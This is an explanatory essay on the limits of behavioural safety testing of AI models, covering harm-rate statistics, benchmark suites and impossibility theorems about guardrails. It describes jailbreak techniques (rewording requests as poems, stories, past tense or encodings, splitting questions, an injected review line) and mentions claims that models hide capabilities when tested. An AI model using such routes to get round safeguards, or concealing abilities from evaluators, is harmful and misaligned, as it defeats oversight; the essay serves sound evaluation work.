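# What behavioural safety tests of AI models can and cannot show

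## What is a behavioural safety test, and what do people conclude from one?

A behavioural safety test examines only an AI model's replies to given inputs, not the billions of learned numbers inside the model that produce them. A tester sends the model a set of prompts, a judge (a person, a program or another model) decides whether each reply counts as harmful, and the tester reports how often replies were judged harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that every major AI laboratory now publishes such evaluations before it deploys a model, and that the laboratories' safety reports and press releases present the scores as grounds for releasing it. Regulators have begun to rely on the same scores.

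An attacker could write a practically unlimited number of prompts, but a test has a finite number, so a few hundred replies have to represent how the model would respond to all the rest. How well they can do that depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw, and people want to draw quite different ones.

### The parts of a test

Take an invented case. A theatre runs a chatbot that sells tickets for a murder mystery, and the theatre does not want the chatbot to give away the murderer. (Real tests use goals such as help with fraud or weapons, but they have the same parts.)

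The test starts from a harmful goal, in this case getting the chatbot to name the murderer. The tester turns the goal into a prompt, which can be as simple as asking who did it, and sends it to a system. The system normally combines a model with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of whatever the user types, and it may also include filters. It also has settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Because of this, the same prompt can get a refusal one time and the murderer's name the next. The judge marks each reply 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, and the score is the share of prompts whose replies were marked harmful.

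Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the same chain in symbols. A system L with settings φ turns a prompt P into a reply R = L(P; φ), and a judge J maps the reply and the prompt to 0 or 1. They add s, the true criterion for harm, which nobody can apply directly to thousands of replies. J stands in for s, often poorly. A judge that searches for the murderer's surname would flag a harmless cast list and miss a reply that identifies the murderer as "the one with the limp". Small errors matter when harmful replies are rare. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200 will report two or three harmful replies out of 500 for a system that gave none. The criterion itself can also be bad. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines a harmful reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus", a precise criterion that has nothing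 to do with safety.

A harm rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model. Kaur lists the other factors as the way the tester tries to draw out harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

### Attacks, attackers and scores

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model give a reply it should refuse. For example, a ticket buyer might ask the theatre's chatbot for a bedtime story in which the murderer confesses. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes jailbreaks as direct attacks, meaning the attacker is the person using the system.

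With *prompt injection* the attacker can be someone else entirely. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and these turn the model against its user's aims. Say a visitor asks the chatbot for a spoiler-free digest of audience reviews, and one review contains a line telling any AI that reads it to name the murderer. This can work because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, a flaw that NIST likens to the decades-old SQL injection attacks on databases. (NIST's own glossary calls this the "indirect" kind, and uses the bare term for any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a trusted prompt.)

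A *threat model* describes who the attacker is and what access, skill, budget and goal they have. The attacker might be a curious ticket buyer with the public chat window, ten minutes and no technical training. Chouldechova and colleagues want the threat model in a form suited to statistical analysis, with a criterion for success, a distribution from which the harmful goals are drawn, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Without these, it is hard to say what quantity a score estimates.

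The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful goals that the judge counts as achieved within a stated number of tries. Suppose the theatre has twenty mysteries in its repertoire, each counted as one goal, and a tester sends ten prompts about each, or 200 in all. Three prompts succeed, each for a different play, so the attack success rate is 3 out of 20, or 15%. But Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, define the rate as the share of all inputs that produce a jailbroken reply, which makes it 3 out of 200, or 1.5%, for the same test. Chouldechova and colleagues call the term misleading because it sounds like a count of attacks, while most studies count goals. Srivastava and colleagues also warn that the rate varies from session to session, and suggest repeating the test.

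Testers choose their prompts in two broad ways. In a *static test*, they fix the prompts before they see the system, as when the theatre asks every new version of its chatbot the same hundred questions. In *adaptive red-teaming*, they base each attempt on how the system answered earlier ones. For example, a tester who notices that the chatbot talks freely about costumes might next ask what the murderer wears in the last act. Static tests are cheap and easy to repeat. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, recommends automated tests particularly where time, expertise or money is short, but says they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), best-practice guidance for evaluators, excludes adversarial probing from its scope.

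### Four claims from one result

Suppose a tester sends each of 500 prompts once to system A and once to system B. The judge marks 3 of A's replies and 9 of B's as harmful, so the rates of harmful replies are 0.6% and 1.8%.

This is indisputable as a description of what the judge recorded, but people want to know more than that. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a comparison with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. Those figures describe the people in the trial. We can infer that future patients will do better only if the trial's patients resemble them. Calling the new treatment superior also requires a value judgement, since it may have worse side effects or cost too much. In press releases, people usually take the same two steps from a safety score in a single sentence.

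Four different claims tend to come out at the other end:

1. Absolute: system A gives harmful replies to fewer than 1% of harmful requests, which is safe enough to release it.
2. Relative: system A does better than system B.
3. Existence: system A can be made to give a harmful reply, and so can system B.
4. Effort: system A takes about three times as much work to break as system B.

The absolute claim depends most on things the test cannot establish. Kaur gives three conditions for inferring how a system will behave in use from how it behaves in a test. The sample must be large enough to rule out luck, the prompts must represent those the system will receive once released, and good behaviour on the test prompts must extend to other prompts. Training system A on these 500 prompts would break the last condition. Someone must also decide what counts as safe enough, which no test can determine.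 For example, a 0.6% failure rate would mean 6,000 harmful replies a day if the system received a million harmful requests a day.

The relative claim is in some ways more modest. When both systems face the same prompts and the same judge, some of the test's faults affect both equally and may cancel. For this to work, the judge must err about equally on A's replies and B's, and the ranking must stay the same when the prompts change. Even then, A may still be unsafe. Engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, distinguish comparative arguments from threshold-based ones. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an AI that helps a human evaluate tenders. Over 200 synthetic cases, decisions by the human and AI together were inconsistent slightly less often than decisions by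 two humans, a gap of 0.2%. The paper classes this as a comparative argument and treats the threshold-based argument as a separate, supporting one. The comparison supports the claim that using the AI is no worse than the present process, which is reassuring only if the present process is tolerable.

One failure is enough to support an existence claim, provided that the judge was right about it and someone can reproduce it, so it makes no difference whether the count was 3 or 9. In Kaur's analysis, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable of it by 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure reports a failure that is not real. An error rate of 1 in 100 therefore multiplies the odds by 100. As Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge, much red-teaming aims only to show that failures exist. It finds examples, including of problems nobody had thought to look for, but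 does not try to measure how common they are.

The example supports the effort claim least. System A gave one harmful reply per 167 prompts and system B one per 56. Those figures indicate how many prompts an attacker would need, on average, if the attacker drew them from the same source as the tester and learned nothing from the replies. A real attacker who found one of the three prompts that worked on A would presumably use it again. The test also kept no record of hours, skill or money. An effort claim needs a record of who tried, for how long, with what tools, and when they stopped.

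### The average case and the worst case

A tester could ask how system A behaves on average, in ordinary use, or how it behaves in the worst case, when the best attacker is looking for failures. The answers can be very different. Suppose a system gives a harmful reply to one ordinary prompt in a million, but also gives one every time a prompt contains a certain odd phrase. It is very safe on average, but in the worst case it has no protection, and once somebody posts the phrase online, the attack needs no skill.

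Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that mainstream AI research has trained people to look at average performance when they should look at the worst case. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for most purposes, but a safety claim has to rule out the other 0.1%. Navaie cites commercial aviation, where the design target for catastrophic failure is below one in a billion per flight hour, but doesn't apply that target to AI, which lacks the accident statistics and stable conditions that make it meaningful in aviation. Navaie does adopt the principle that evidence should get stronger as the possible harm gets more severe and harder to undo. That seems right, and it means the choice between average and worst case depends on the harm. The average is most of what matters if a chatbot is occasionally rude, but if it might help somebody make a weapon, a single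 successful attacker may be enough to cause severe harm.

The 0.6% in the example is not an answer to either question. It is an average over a list of harmful requests that somebody wrote. Most users seldom send such requests, so the figure overstates how often they will encounter a failure if they mostly ask about other things. It also doesn't measure how the model responds to the most effective prompt, because nobody searched for that prompt.

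### From program testing to jailbreak suites

The worry is older than language models. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) wrote that testing is a very effective way to show that a program has bugs, but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". His *On the reliability of programs* gives the example of a machine that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and trying them all at 2^14 per second would take some 30,000 years. Dijkstra argued that testing a sample was no substitute, because it could miss whole classes of critical cases. His remedy was to stop treating the program as a black box and reason from its internal structure, which a behavioural test by definition does not examine.

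Dijkstra's remark needs one change when applied to AI, because he wanted the multiplier to be right on every input, whereas a safety test often aims only to show that harmful behaviour is rare. By Kaur's calculation, several hundred prompts with no harmful response are decent evidence against a harm that appears once in a hundred prompts, but almost no evidence against one that appears once in a hundred thousand.

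Standard suites for language models appeared in 2023 and 2024. AdvBench (2023) is a fixed list of harmful requests, with 520 in the version that Kaur uses as a benchmark. *HarmBench* (2024) ran 18 red-teaming methods against 33 language models within one framework, because earlier evaluations had been too narrow and too hard to compare. *JailbreakBench* (2024) added a public leaderboard and an archive of successful prompts so that other researchers could check results, and it accepted adaptive attacks as well as fixed ones. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer suites, which gives a system each harmful request both plainly and reworked as a jailbreak.

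## Why can no test suite cover every attack?

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each token in a 20-token prompt, roughly one sentence, can be any of the 100,000, so there are (10^5)^20 = 10^100 possible prompts of that length alone. If eight billion people had each sent a million prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have sent fewer than 10^34 prompts in total.

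Most of those prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense in each position, there would be 10^20 sensible prompts. A tester who sent a thousand a second would need about three billion years to try them all. Real prompts can also be much longer than a sentence. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, points out that current models accept a library shelf's worth of text at once, and that Earth does not have the resources to try every string that fits.

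A model can receive too many different inputs to test them all, but that alone doesn't make a small set of tests inadequate. Bridges also face an unlimited number of combinations of wind, temperature and traffic, and engineers certify them after testing very few. They can predict from the loads they tested how the structure will handle others. If an aircraft wing survives one and a half times the largest load expected in service, engineers don't need to test every smaller load.

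Software testers do something similar. They sort the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, and try a few from each class. If a chatbot's replies depended only on the topic of the request, and there were 500 topics, 500 prompts would cover all 10^100. So the number of possible prompts doesn't by itself prevent coverage. Coverage fails if behaviour on the tested prompts is a poor guide to behaviour on the others, in particular if nobody knows the classes beforehand. Whether this is true of language models is an empirical question.

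### The same request in other words

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They had a model rewrite 1,200 harmful requests from a standard MLCommons suite as poems, with fixed instructions to keep each request's meaning and add nothing harmful. They then sent each version once to each of 25 models from nine companies. Three models judged the replies by majority vote, and people checked a sample of 600. The judges marked 8.08% of the replies to the prose requests as unsafe, compared with 43.07% of the replies to the poems.

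The prose score was a rough guide to the verse score. The seven models with the lowest rates in prose, all made by OpenAI or Anthropic, stayed below 10% in verse. The eighth was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and anyone who had seen only its prose score would have put it in the same group:

| Model | Unsafe replies to prose | Unsafe replies to verse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2.16% | 3.73% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.27% | 0.60% |
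| Qwen3-Max | 2.93% | 55.44% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 8.81% | 76.71% |
| Grok 4 | 16.04% | 34.40% |

Grok 4 did more than five times worse than Qwen3-Max in prose and considerably better in verse.

These numbers call for caution. One model wrote all 1,200 poems, so they represent one style of verse, and the three judges were also among the 25 models under test. "Universal" in the title is too strong, since Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on poems than on prose. Bisconti and colleagues also found that small models often refused more than larger ones from the same company, and suggest that the small ones may not have understood the poems. If so, some of those refusals came from poor reading, and a more capable successor might not refuse. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe the best current systems. Still, the design supports the main finding well, because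 each request served as its own control and only its form changed.

The usual explanation for why form matters so much is *mismatched generalisation*. A model learns to read from an enormous range of text, including poems, ciphers and minor languages, but it learns to refuse from a much narrower range of examples, mostly in plain prose. It can therefore understand a request written in a form in which it never learned to refuse.

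If that is right, other ways of rewording a request should also work, and several do. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) describes the same effect for requests framed as stories. A single prompt, with no follow-up and no tailoring to the model, worked to some extent on every model family in the study. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, put harmful requests into the past tense, as though the user were asking about history, and their success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88%. They allowed 20 rewordings of each request, compared with one direct attempt, so some of the rise comes from repetition. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, cites work in which translating requests into a language with little training text was enough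 to get past a model's safety training.

Filters can also miss attacks that were absent from their training. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) includes a small experiment on LlamaGuard, a model that screens prompts for another model. LlamaGuard blocked 72 of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts. When the prompts were rewritten in three ways that were absent from its training, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12% of them. The 12% was for a common text encoding that any programmer can easily reverse.

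Young's own, larger experiment compared ten filter models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, the highest share of any model, but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

Those gaps don't quite compare like with like, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, against 10 of the new ones. A filter that lets almost everything through therefore gets a good public score. Young reports a drop of 26 points for LlamaGuard-3-8B. But Young's separate scores for harmful and harmless prompts imply that this filter caught 21 or 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its gap more or less disappears. Qwen3Guard-8B's gap remains almost as large, since it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and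 at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

The cause of the remaining gap is less clear. Qwen3Guard-8B's training data may have included the public prompts. The new prompts may also be harder, since Young wrote them for this purpose, and some are debatable. In one printed example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database, and plenty of honest vendors would send that message. Young accepts that the data can't separate these explanations. Under either one, someone who chose a filter by its public score would have overestimated how well it handles new prompts like these.

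A much smaller change than a new genre can sometimes alter the result. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for attacks on which slight changes alter the judge's verdict, and found some where it flipped unusually often. A model that withstands two very similar attacks might therefore still fail against one that falls between them.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models mostly refused harmful requests in verse as they did in prose, so training can evidently generalise a good deal. But it is hard for a tester to know how much. Few people would have listed poems as a separate class of input before somebody tried them. Test designers should add poems to their suites now, but this won't show how models respond to forms that nobody has tried yet.

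### Arvan's two functions

In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan draws the much stronger conclusion that no amount of testing can reliably show that a model will keep behaving well.

Arvan compares two functions that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity, at midnight on 1 January 2026, and to lie after that. The two give the same answers before that date, so no test before then could reveal which one the model had learned. (The date has passed, but any later one would work as well.) Any finite record of good behaviour fits infinitely many such functions. Arvan adds that testers can't create the conditions that matter most. They can have a model simulate control of critical infrastructure, but no safety test has given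 a model actual power over humanity. In Arvan's view, studying the model's internals doesn't help either, because that evidence is also finite.

The logic is fine, but it applies to any conclusion drawn from finite evidence. Nelson Goodman made the point about emeralds in 1955. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. It fits equally well the hypothesis that emeralds are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Similarly, a bridge's record of standing for a century is consistent with its collapsing next week. If underdetermination were a reason to give up on testing AI, it would also be a reason to give up on testing bridges and medicines. It would also undermine Arvan's own remedy, which is to manage AI as we manage people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter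 bad, because our evidence that those practices work is finite too.

Underdetermination applies to the bridge too, but AI could differ in how seriously we have to take the strange hypotheses. Physics and the long history of other bridges give us no reason to think that Tuesdays matter to the bridge. We have no comparable theory of what a language model has learned. We also know that models' refusals can depend on things that look irrelevant, such as whether a request rhymes, and cryptographers have shown how to plant hidden triggers that no efficient test can find. Arvan also says that models can tell when they are being tested and that they hide what they can do. If this empirical claim is true, it is a much better reason to distrust a clean test record than the existence of infinitely many functions.

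Some philosophers have stopped trying to prove that induction works and argue only that nothing else does better. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply Gerhard Schurz's version of this argument to language models. Schurz relies on algorithms that learn from the errors of all available prediction methods. Over many rounds, such an algorithm's average shortfall against the best method shrinks towards zero. This is a decent argument for continuing to test, monitor and correct models. But the guarantee concerns an average over many predictions, so it offers little reassurance when a single wrong prediction could be catastrophic.

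### Vassilev's theorem

In May 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published a mathematical proof in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* that developed the 2025 preprint. NIST announced the proof in June, and Vassilev told the agency that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts. The trade press took this at face value, as in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

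In the preprint, as revised in April 2026, the proof goes like this:

1. An organisation has a policy that blocks unacceptable prompts. Call the set of all blocked prompts Γ. This set is infinite, because anyone can put a harmless sentence about the weather in front of a blocked prompt and get a longer blocked prompt.
2. A checker is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof. It accepts if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. Vassilev counts guardrails of every kind as checkers.
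3. Choose a number n. For a prompt x in Γ, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So T is true for infinitely many prompts in Γ.
4. Now write a program that works through all the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, shortest first, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T. This program consists of some fixed text plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If the fixed text takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits.
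5. Suppose the program finds such an x. Then a program of 10,020 bits has output x, just after the checker accepted a proof that only programs of more than a million bits can do so. That is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds. T is true for infinitely many blocked prompts, and the checker can't verify it for any of them.

A string's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The steps above follow Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and they are valid as mathematics about program length. (Vassilev no longer mentions Gödel in the abstract of the journal version, though NIST discusses him at length in its announcement.) In the preprint, Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system.

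That conclusion doesn't follow. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the proof yet, so the objections below come from reading the proof itself, and anyone can check them against it.

The unprovable statement is about program length, which has nothing to do with getting past a filter. Suppose the theatre from the earlier example blocks every prompt that contains the word "murderer", and somebody types "murderer" followed by a very long string of random letters. No checker can prove that the shortest program for this prompt is as long as it really is, but the filter still blocks the prompt because it only has to find one word. Every prompt in the proof is blocked too, because each one comes from Γ, which is defined as the set of prompts that the policy blocks. Just before the theorem, Vassilev gives an example of a statement that would have mattered, that x is an adversarial prompt that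 is unacceptable under the policy. If no checker could prove some true statement of that form, filters would face a real limit, but the proof doesn't use a statement of that form.

A second problem is that the theorem holds even for systems that nobody can break, so it cannot show that all systems are breakable. For example, no prompt can jailbreak a chatbot that refuses every prompt. Yet this chatbot's Γ contains all possible prompts, so Γ is infinite and every step of the proof is valid.

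Proving a result about jailbreaks requires assuming that the system answers an open-ended range of requests, with no sharp line between harmful and harmless ones. Assuming only that the system has some use is not enough, because a chatbot that answers ten exactly worded questions about showtimes and refuses everything else is some use to a theatre and still perfectly safe. Vassilev assumes only that AI systems compute. This generality, which Vassilev presents as the proof's great strength, is closer to being the reason that the proof doesn't establish anything about jailbreaks.

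The version for real systems has a further problem. A real model accepts prompts only up to a certain length, so Γ is finite, and Vassilev considers two cases. In one, each blocked prompt is the output of some program of n bits or fewer, so T is false for all of them. The checker accepts no proof of T for these prompts, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify, and here the checker is correctly rejecting proofs of a false one.

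This case is not rare either. A program can always output a prompt by containing it word for word, so every prompt has a program only slightly longer than itself. The proof works only if n is smaller than the complexity of some blocked prompt but larger than the search program, which has to include the checker. If a model accepts a million tokens, at four characters a token and eight bits a character, its longest prompts have about 32 million bits. A filter with eight billion parameters, at 16 bits each, has 128 billion. Unless somebody can compress that filter about 4,000 times, no value of n meets both conditions. The argument does work with a smaller checker, but what the checker misses is again a fact about program length. And for a finite set of prompts, a list of all the prompts to block would be a perfect filter. Nobody could write that list, but this follows from the counting argument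 and does not depend on Gödel's work.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), inspired by Vassilev, sets out a related result more explicitly. It uses x to encode an input, the system's output and the policy together, and P(x) to mean that the output complies with the policy. Hasan assumes that compliant cases are plentiful, meaning that for infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the 2^m strings of length m comply, where d is a constant. Some compliant cases therefore have very high Kolmogorov complexity. Hasan then proves that for large enough n, no sound formal system can prove "P(x) and the complexity of x exceeds n".

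The theorem is correct, but it explicitly joins compliance to complexity, and the difficulty comes entirely from complexity. If the policy is that a reply must not contain the word "murderer", a simple program can certify every compliant reply, however complex. Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity is therefore false for a policy like this one. Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each output. That seems a good idea, but it works only for outputs whose compliance somebody can prove.

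NIST's announcement still gives good practical advice. Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and preparation to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. The record of successful jailbreaks already supported this advice without any theorem.

### Results that assume more

Other limits on filters and safety training rest on stronger assumptions but are more relevant to actual attacks. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Safety training can make the bad component's weight tiny, but unless the weight is zero, a prompt can raise it. Each sentence that the bad component is more likely to produce than the good one shifts the odds towards the bad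 one, as evidence does in Bayes' rule. Suppose the bad component starts at one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely to come from it as from the good one. After 20 sentences the odds are about even, and after 30 they are about a thousand to one in favour of the bad component.

Within this framework, every behaviour with a non-zero probability has some prompt that will bring it out, and training that only makes the behaviour rarer makes the necessary prompt longer. After a thousandfold reduction, the attacker in the example needs just ten more sentences. A suite of short prompts could miss such failures completely. The weak point is the assumption that a model is a mixture of distinguishable components. Vassilev objects that the result depends on this assumption, and notes that Wolf and colleagues themselves call for more realistic ones. A model that became more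 resistant as a strange prompt went on would not fit the framework.

Glukhov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, look at filters that try to judge what a text means. They use Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what those programs compute. A language model can follow instructions that amount to a program, such as putting its answer into a cipher the user has just described. The filter then has to work out what the output would mean to somebody with the key. Users can also split a request into questions whose answers are each harmless. A ticket buyer who wants to know who the murderer is could ask in separate conversations which characters have an alibi, until only one is left.

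Undecidability is a weaker limit than it sounds, because it only rules out a filter that is right about every possible case. A filter could still block whatever it can't read, but it would also refuse some honest users who like ciphers. Spelda and Stritecky call the result important but hard to apply to real models, which seems fair for the part that uses Rice's theorem. The trick with the alibis doesn't depend on that theorem, and it also works on people.

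*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to describing how companies build these systems. Companies want filters to be cheap and fast, so a filter usually has much less computing power than the model it guards. The paper proves that an attacker can exploit this difference by hiding a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. The filter cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one that contains a similar puzzle.

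The proof depends on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems are hard. It also shows only that some models are vulnerable, namely those that will solve the puzzle and then carry out the request inside. A filter could block all such puzzles, but that would also block harmless ones, so usefulness is again a condition, this time stated explicitly. The result does not settle what could be achieved by a filter as capable as its model, or by a model that judges the request after solving the puzzle.

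Some hardness results also limit attackers. Spelda and Stritecky study a bound on the number of mistakes a model will make in producing a safe response to a forbidden request. Under a common assumption in complexity theory, no reasonably fast algorithm can even approximate this bound. Developers therefore can't predict the model's failures, and neither can attackers if the developer keeps the safe responses used in training secret. This probably helps defenders less than it appears to, because an attacker needs to find only one mistake, not predict how many there will be, and can look for one by trying different prompts, such as a harmful request written in verse.

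### Filters and test suites

Nearly all these theorems are about filters or refusals. A filter has to classify every prompt that arrives, and one error can be enough for an attacker to succeed. A test suite is a sample that people use to judge the system, and it plays no part in handling prompts while the system is in use.

What a filter can block and what a test can show have different limits. A chatbot that answers only ten permitted questions has a perfect filter, but no suite of a thousand prompts could prove that from outside, because a chatbot that a single secret password unlocks would probably also refuse all thousand. Someone who read the code could confirm it in a minute. And even if every useful system has a prompt that defeats it, a tester still wouldn't know whether the suite contains that prompt, or whether an attacker would need an afternoon or a century to find it.

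For the worst case, a finite suite is therefore not enough by itself. Testers also need a reason to think that the untested prompts resemble the tested ones, and for current language models the evidence from rewording makes such a reason hard to find. Testers can, however, estimate the average harm rate for a stated source by drawing prompts from it at random, even if it contains 10^100 prompts. The precision depends on how many prompts they draw, just as a poll of a thousand voters is about as precise in a country of three hundred million people as in one of five million. If the 1,200 MLCommons requests count as a random sample of harmful requests in prose, they put Qwen3-Max's harm rate for such requests at 2.93%, give or take about one percentage point. That estimate would be just as precise whatever the model's rate in verse, which turned out to be 55%.

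## How much does a test with no failures prove?

Qwen3-Max failed on about 35 of the 1,200 prose requests, but tests often find no failures. Suppose a tester draws 520 harmful requests at random from some source (AdvBench has 520), sends each one once, and the judge marks no reply as harmful. The observed harm rate is zero, but a system that fails once per thousand requests would pass the same test more than half the time.

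### The zero-failure bound

If the true harm rate is p, a random prompt gets a harmless reply with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all get harmless replies with probability (1 − p)^n. For 520 prompts, that probability is about 0.5% if the harm rate is 1%, and 59% if the harm rate is 0.1%.

The usual upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean result would have had a probability of exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

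p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of eight suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and if none of them produced a failure, the bound would be 0.14%, or one in 701.

The 95% in "95 percent upper bound" describes the method. If the true rate were above 0.57%, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. It doesn't follow that the rate is below 0.57% with 95% probability, because that probability also depends on what we knew about the system before the test.

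Testers should avoid the familiar margin of error when a test finds no failures. Its formula multiplies the observed failure rate by one minus that rate, so the margin is zero however few prompts were tested. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites a finding by Bowyer and colleagues that intervals of this kind are unreliable for evaluations of a few hundred items or fewer.

The same equation gives the number of prompts a tester needs. For a system with a 1% harm rate to have less than a 5% chance of passing, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the tester needs 299 prompts. At a rate of 0.1% the number is 2,995, and at 0.001% it is about 300,000.

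### How far should a clean result change our minds?

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security-testing company, and published this analysis in July 2026. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a system. If it is unacceptable, its harm rate is p_u. If it is acceptable, its harm rate is p_s, which is r times p_u. Most of the calculations use r = 0.5, since a halved rate is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

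Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

By Bayes' rule, we multiply our earlier odds that the system is unacceptable by Λ. If the unacceptable failure rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, Λ is 0.073 after 520 prompts with no failures, so someone who started with even odds should favour the acceptable rate by about 14 to 1. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 after the same number of prompts, and the probability that the system is unacceptable falls only from 50% to 44%.

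To shift the odds by a chosen factor, a tester sets Λ to a threshold τ (0.1 for a tenfold shift) and solves for n, which comes to roughly −ln τ / [p_u(1 − r)]. Kaur's main sample sizes, with r = 0.5, are:

| Unacceptable harm rate | Prompts for under a 5% chance of passing | Prompts for a tenfold shift in odds | Prompts for a hundredfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
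| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur uses these figures to argue against people who call safety benchmarks close to worthless. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, a suite the size of AdvBench can support a tenfold shift, which Kaur considers a stronger claim than any that developers now make in their safety reports. (Showing that one system fails less often than another takes many more prompts.)

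The last two columns depend heavily on r, though, and the tester chooses r. For an unacceptable rate of 1%, the formula gives:

| Acceptable rate | Prompts for a tenfold shift | Shift from 520 clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 230 | 186-fold |
| 0.1% | 255 | 111-fold |
| 0.5% | 458 | 14-fold |
| 0.9% | 2,281 | 1.7-fold |

The same result with no failures is almost decisive in the top row but almost worthless in the bottom row. A developer can get an impressive factor by choosing a very low acceptable rate to compare with the unacceptable one, so it is important to fix both rates before the test. The 5% column avoids this problem because it uses only one rate.

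Kaur also calculates when one failure in n prompts is stronger evidence than a clean result. The two are equally strong when p_u is about ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)], which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. The failure is stronger when p_u is lower. At 0.001%, for instance, one failure raises the probability that the system is unacceptable from 50% to 67%, while a clean result barely changes it.

When p_u is above 0.13%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure, which Kaur presents as an unexpected point in favour of benchmarks. The comparison means less than it seems to, because once p_u is above about 0.27%, a single failure in 520 prompts is also evidence for the acceptable rate. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, we would expect about five failures from the unacceptable system and between two and three from the acceptable one, so one failure favours the acceptable rate and no failures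 favours it more strongly. A clean result is almost no evidence about whether the system can produce the harm at all.

The shift needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unacceptable system is L times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. Release is then the better choice only if the odds that the system is unacceptable are at most 1 to L. If those odds were O before the test, Λ must be at most 1/(L × O) after a clean result. For a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a wrong delay, Λ must be 0.01 or less, which is the last column of Kaur's figures. If the regulator instead started with odds of 1 to 9 that the system is unacceptable, 478 prompts would be enough at a harm rate of 1%, rather than 915.

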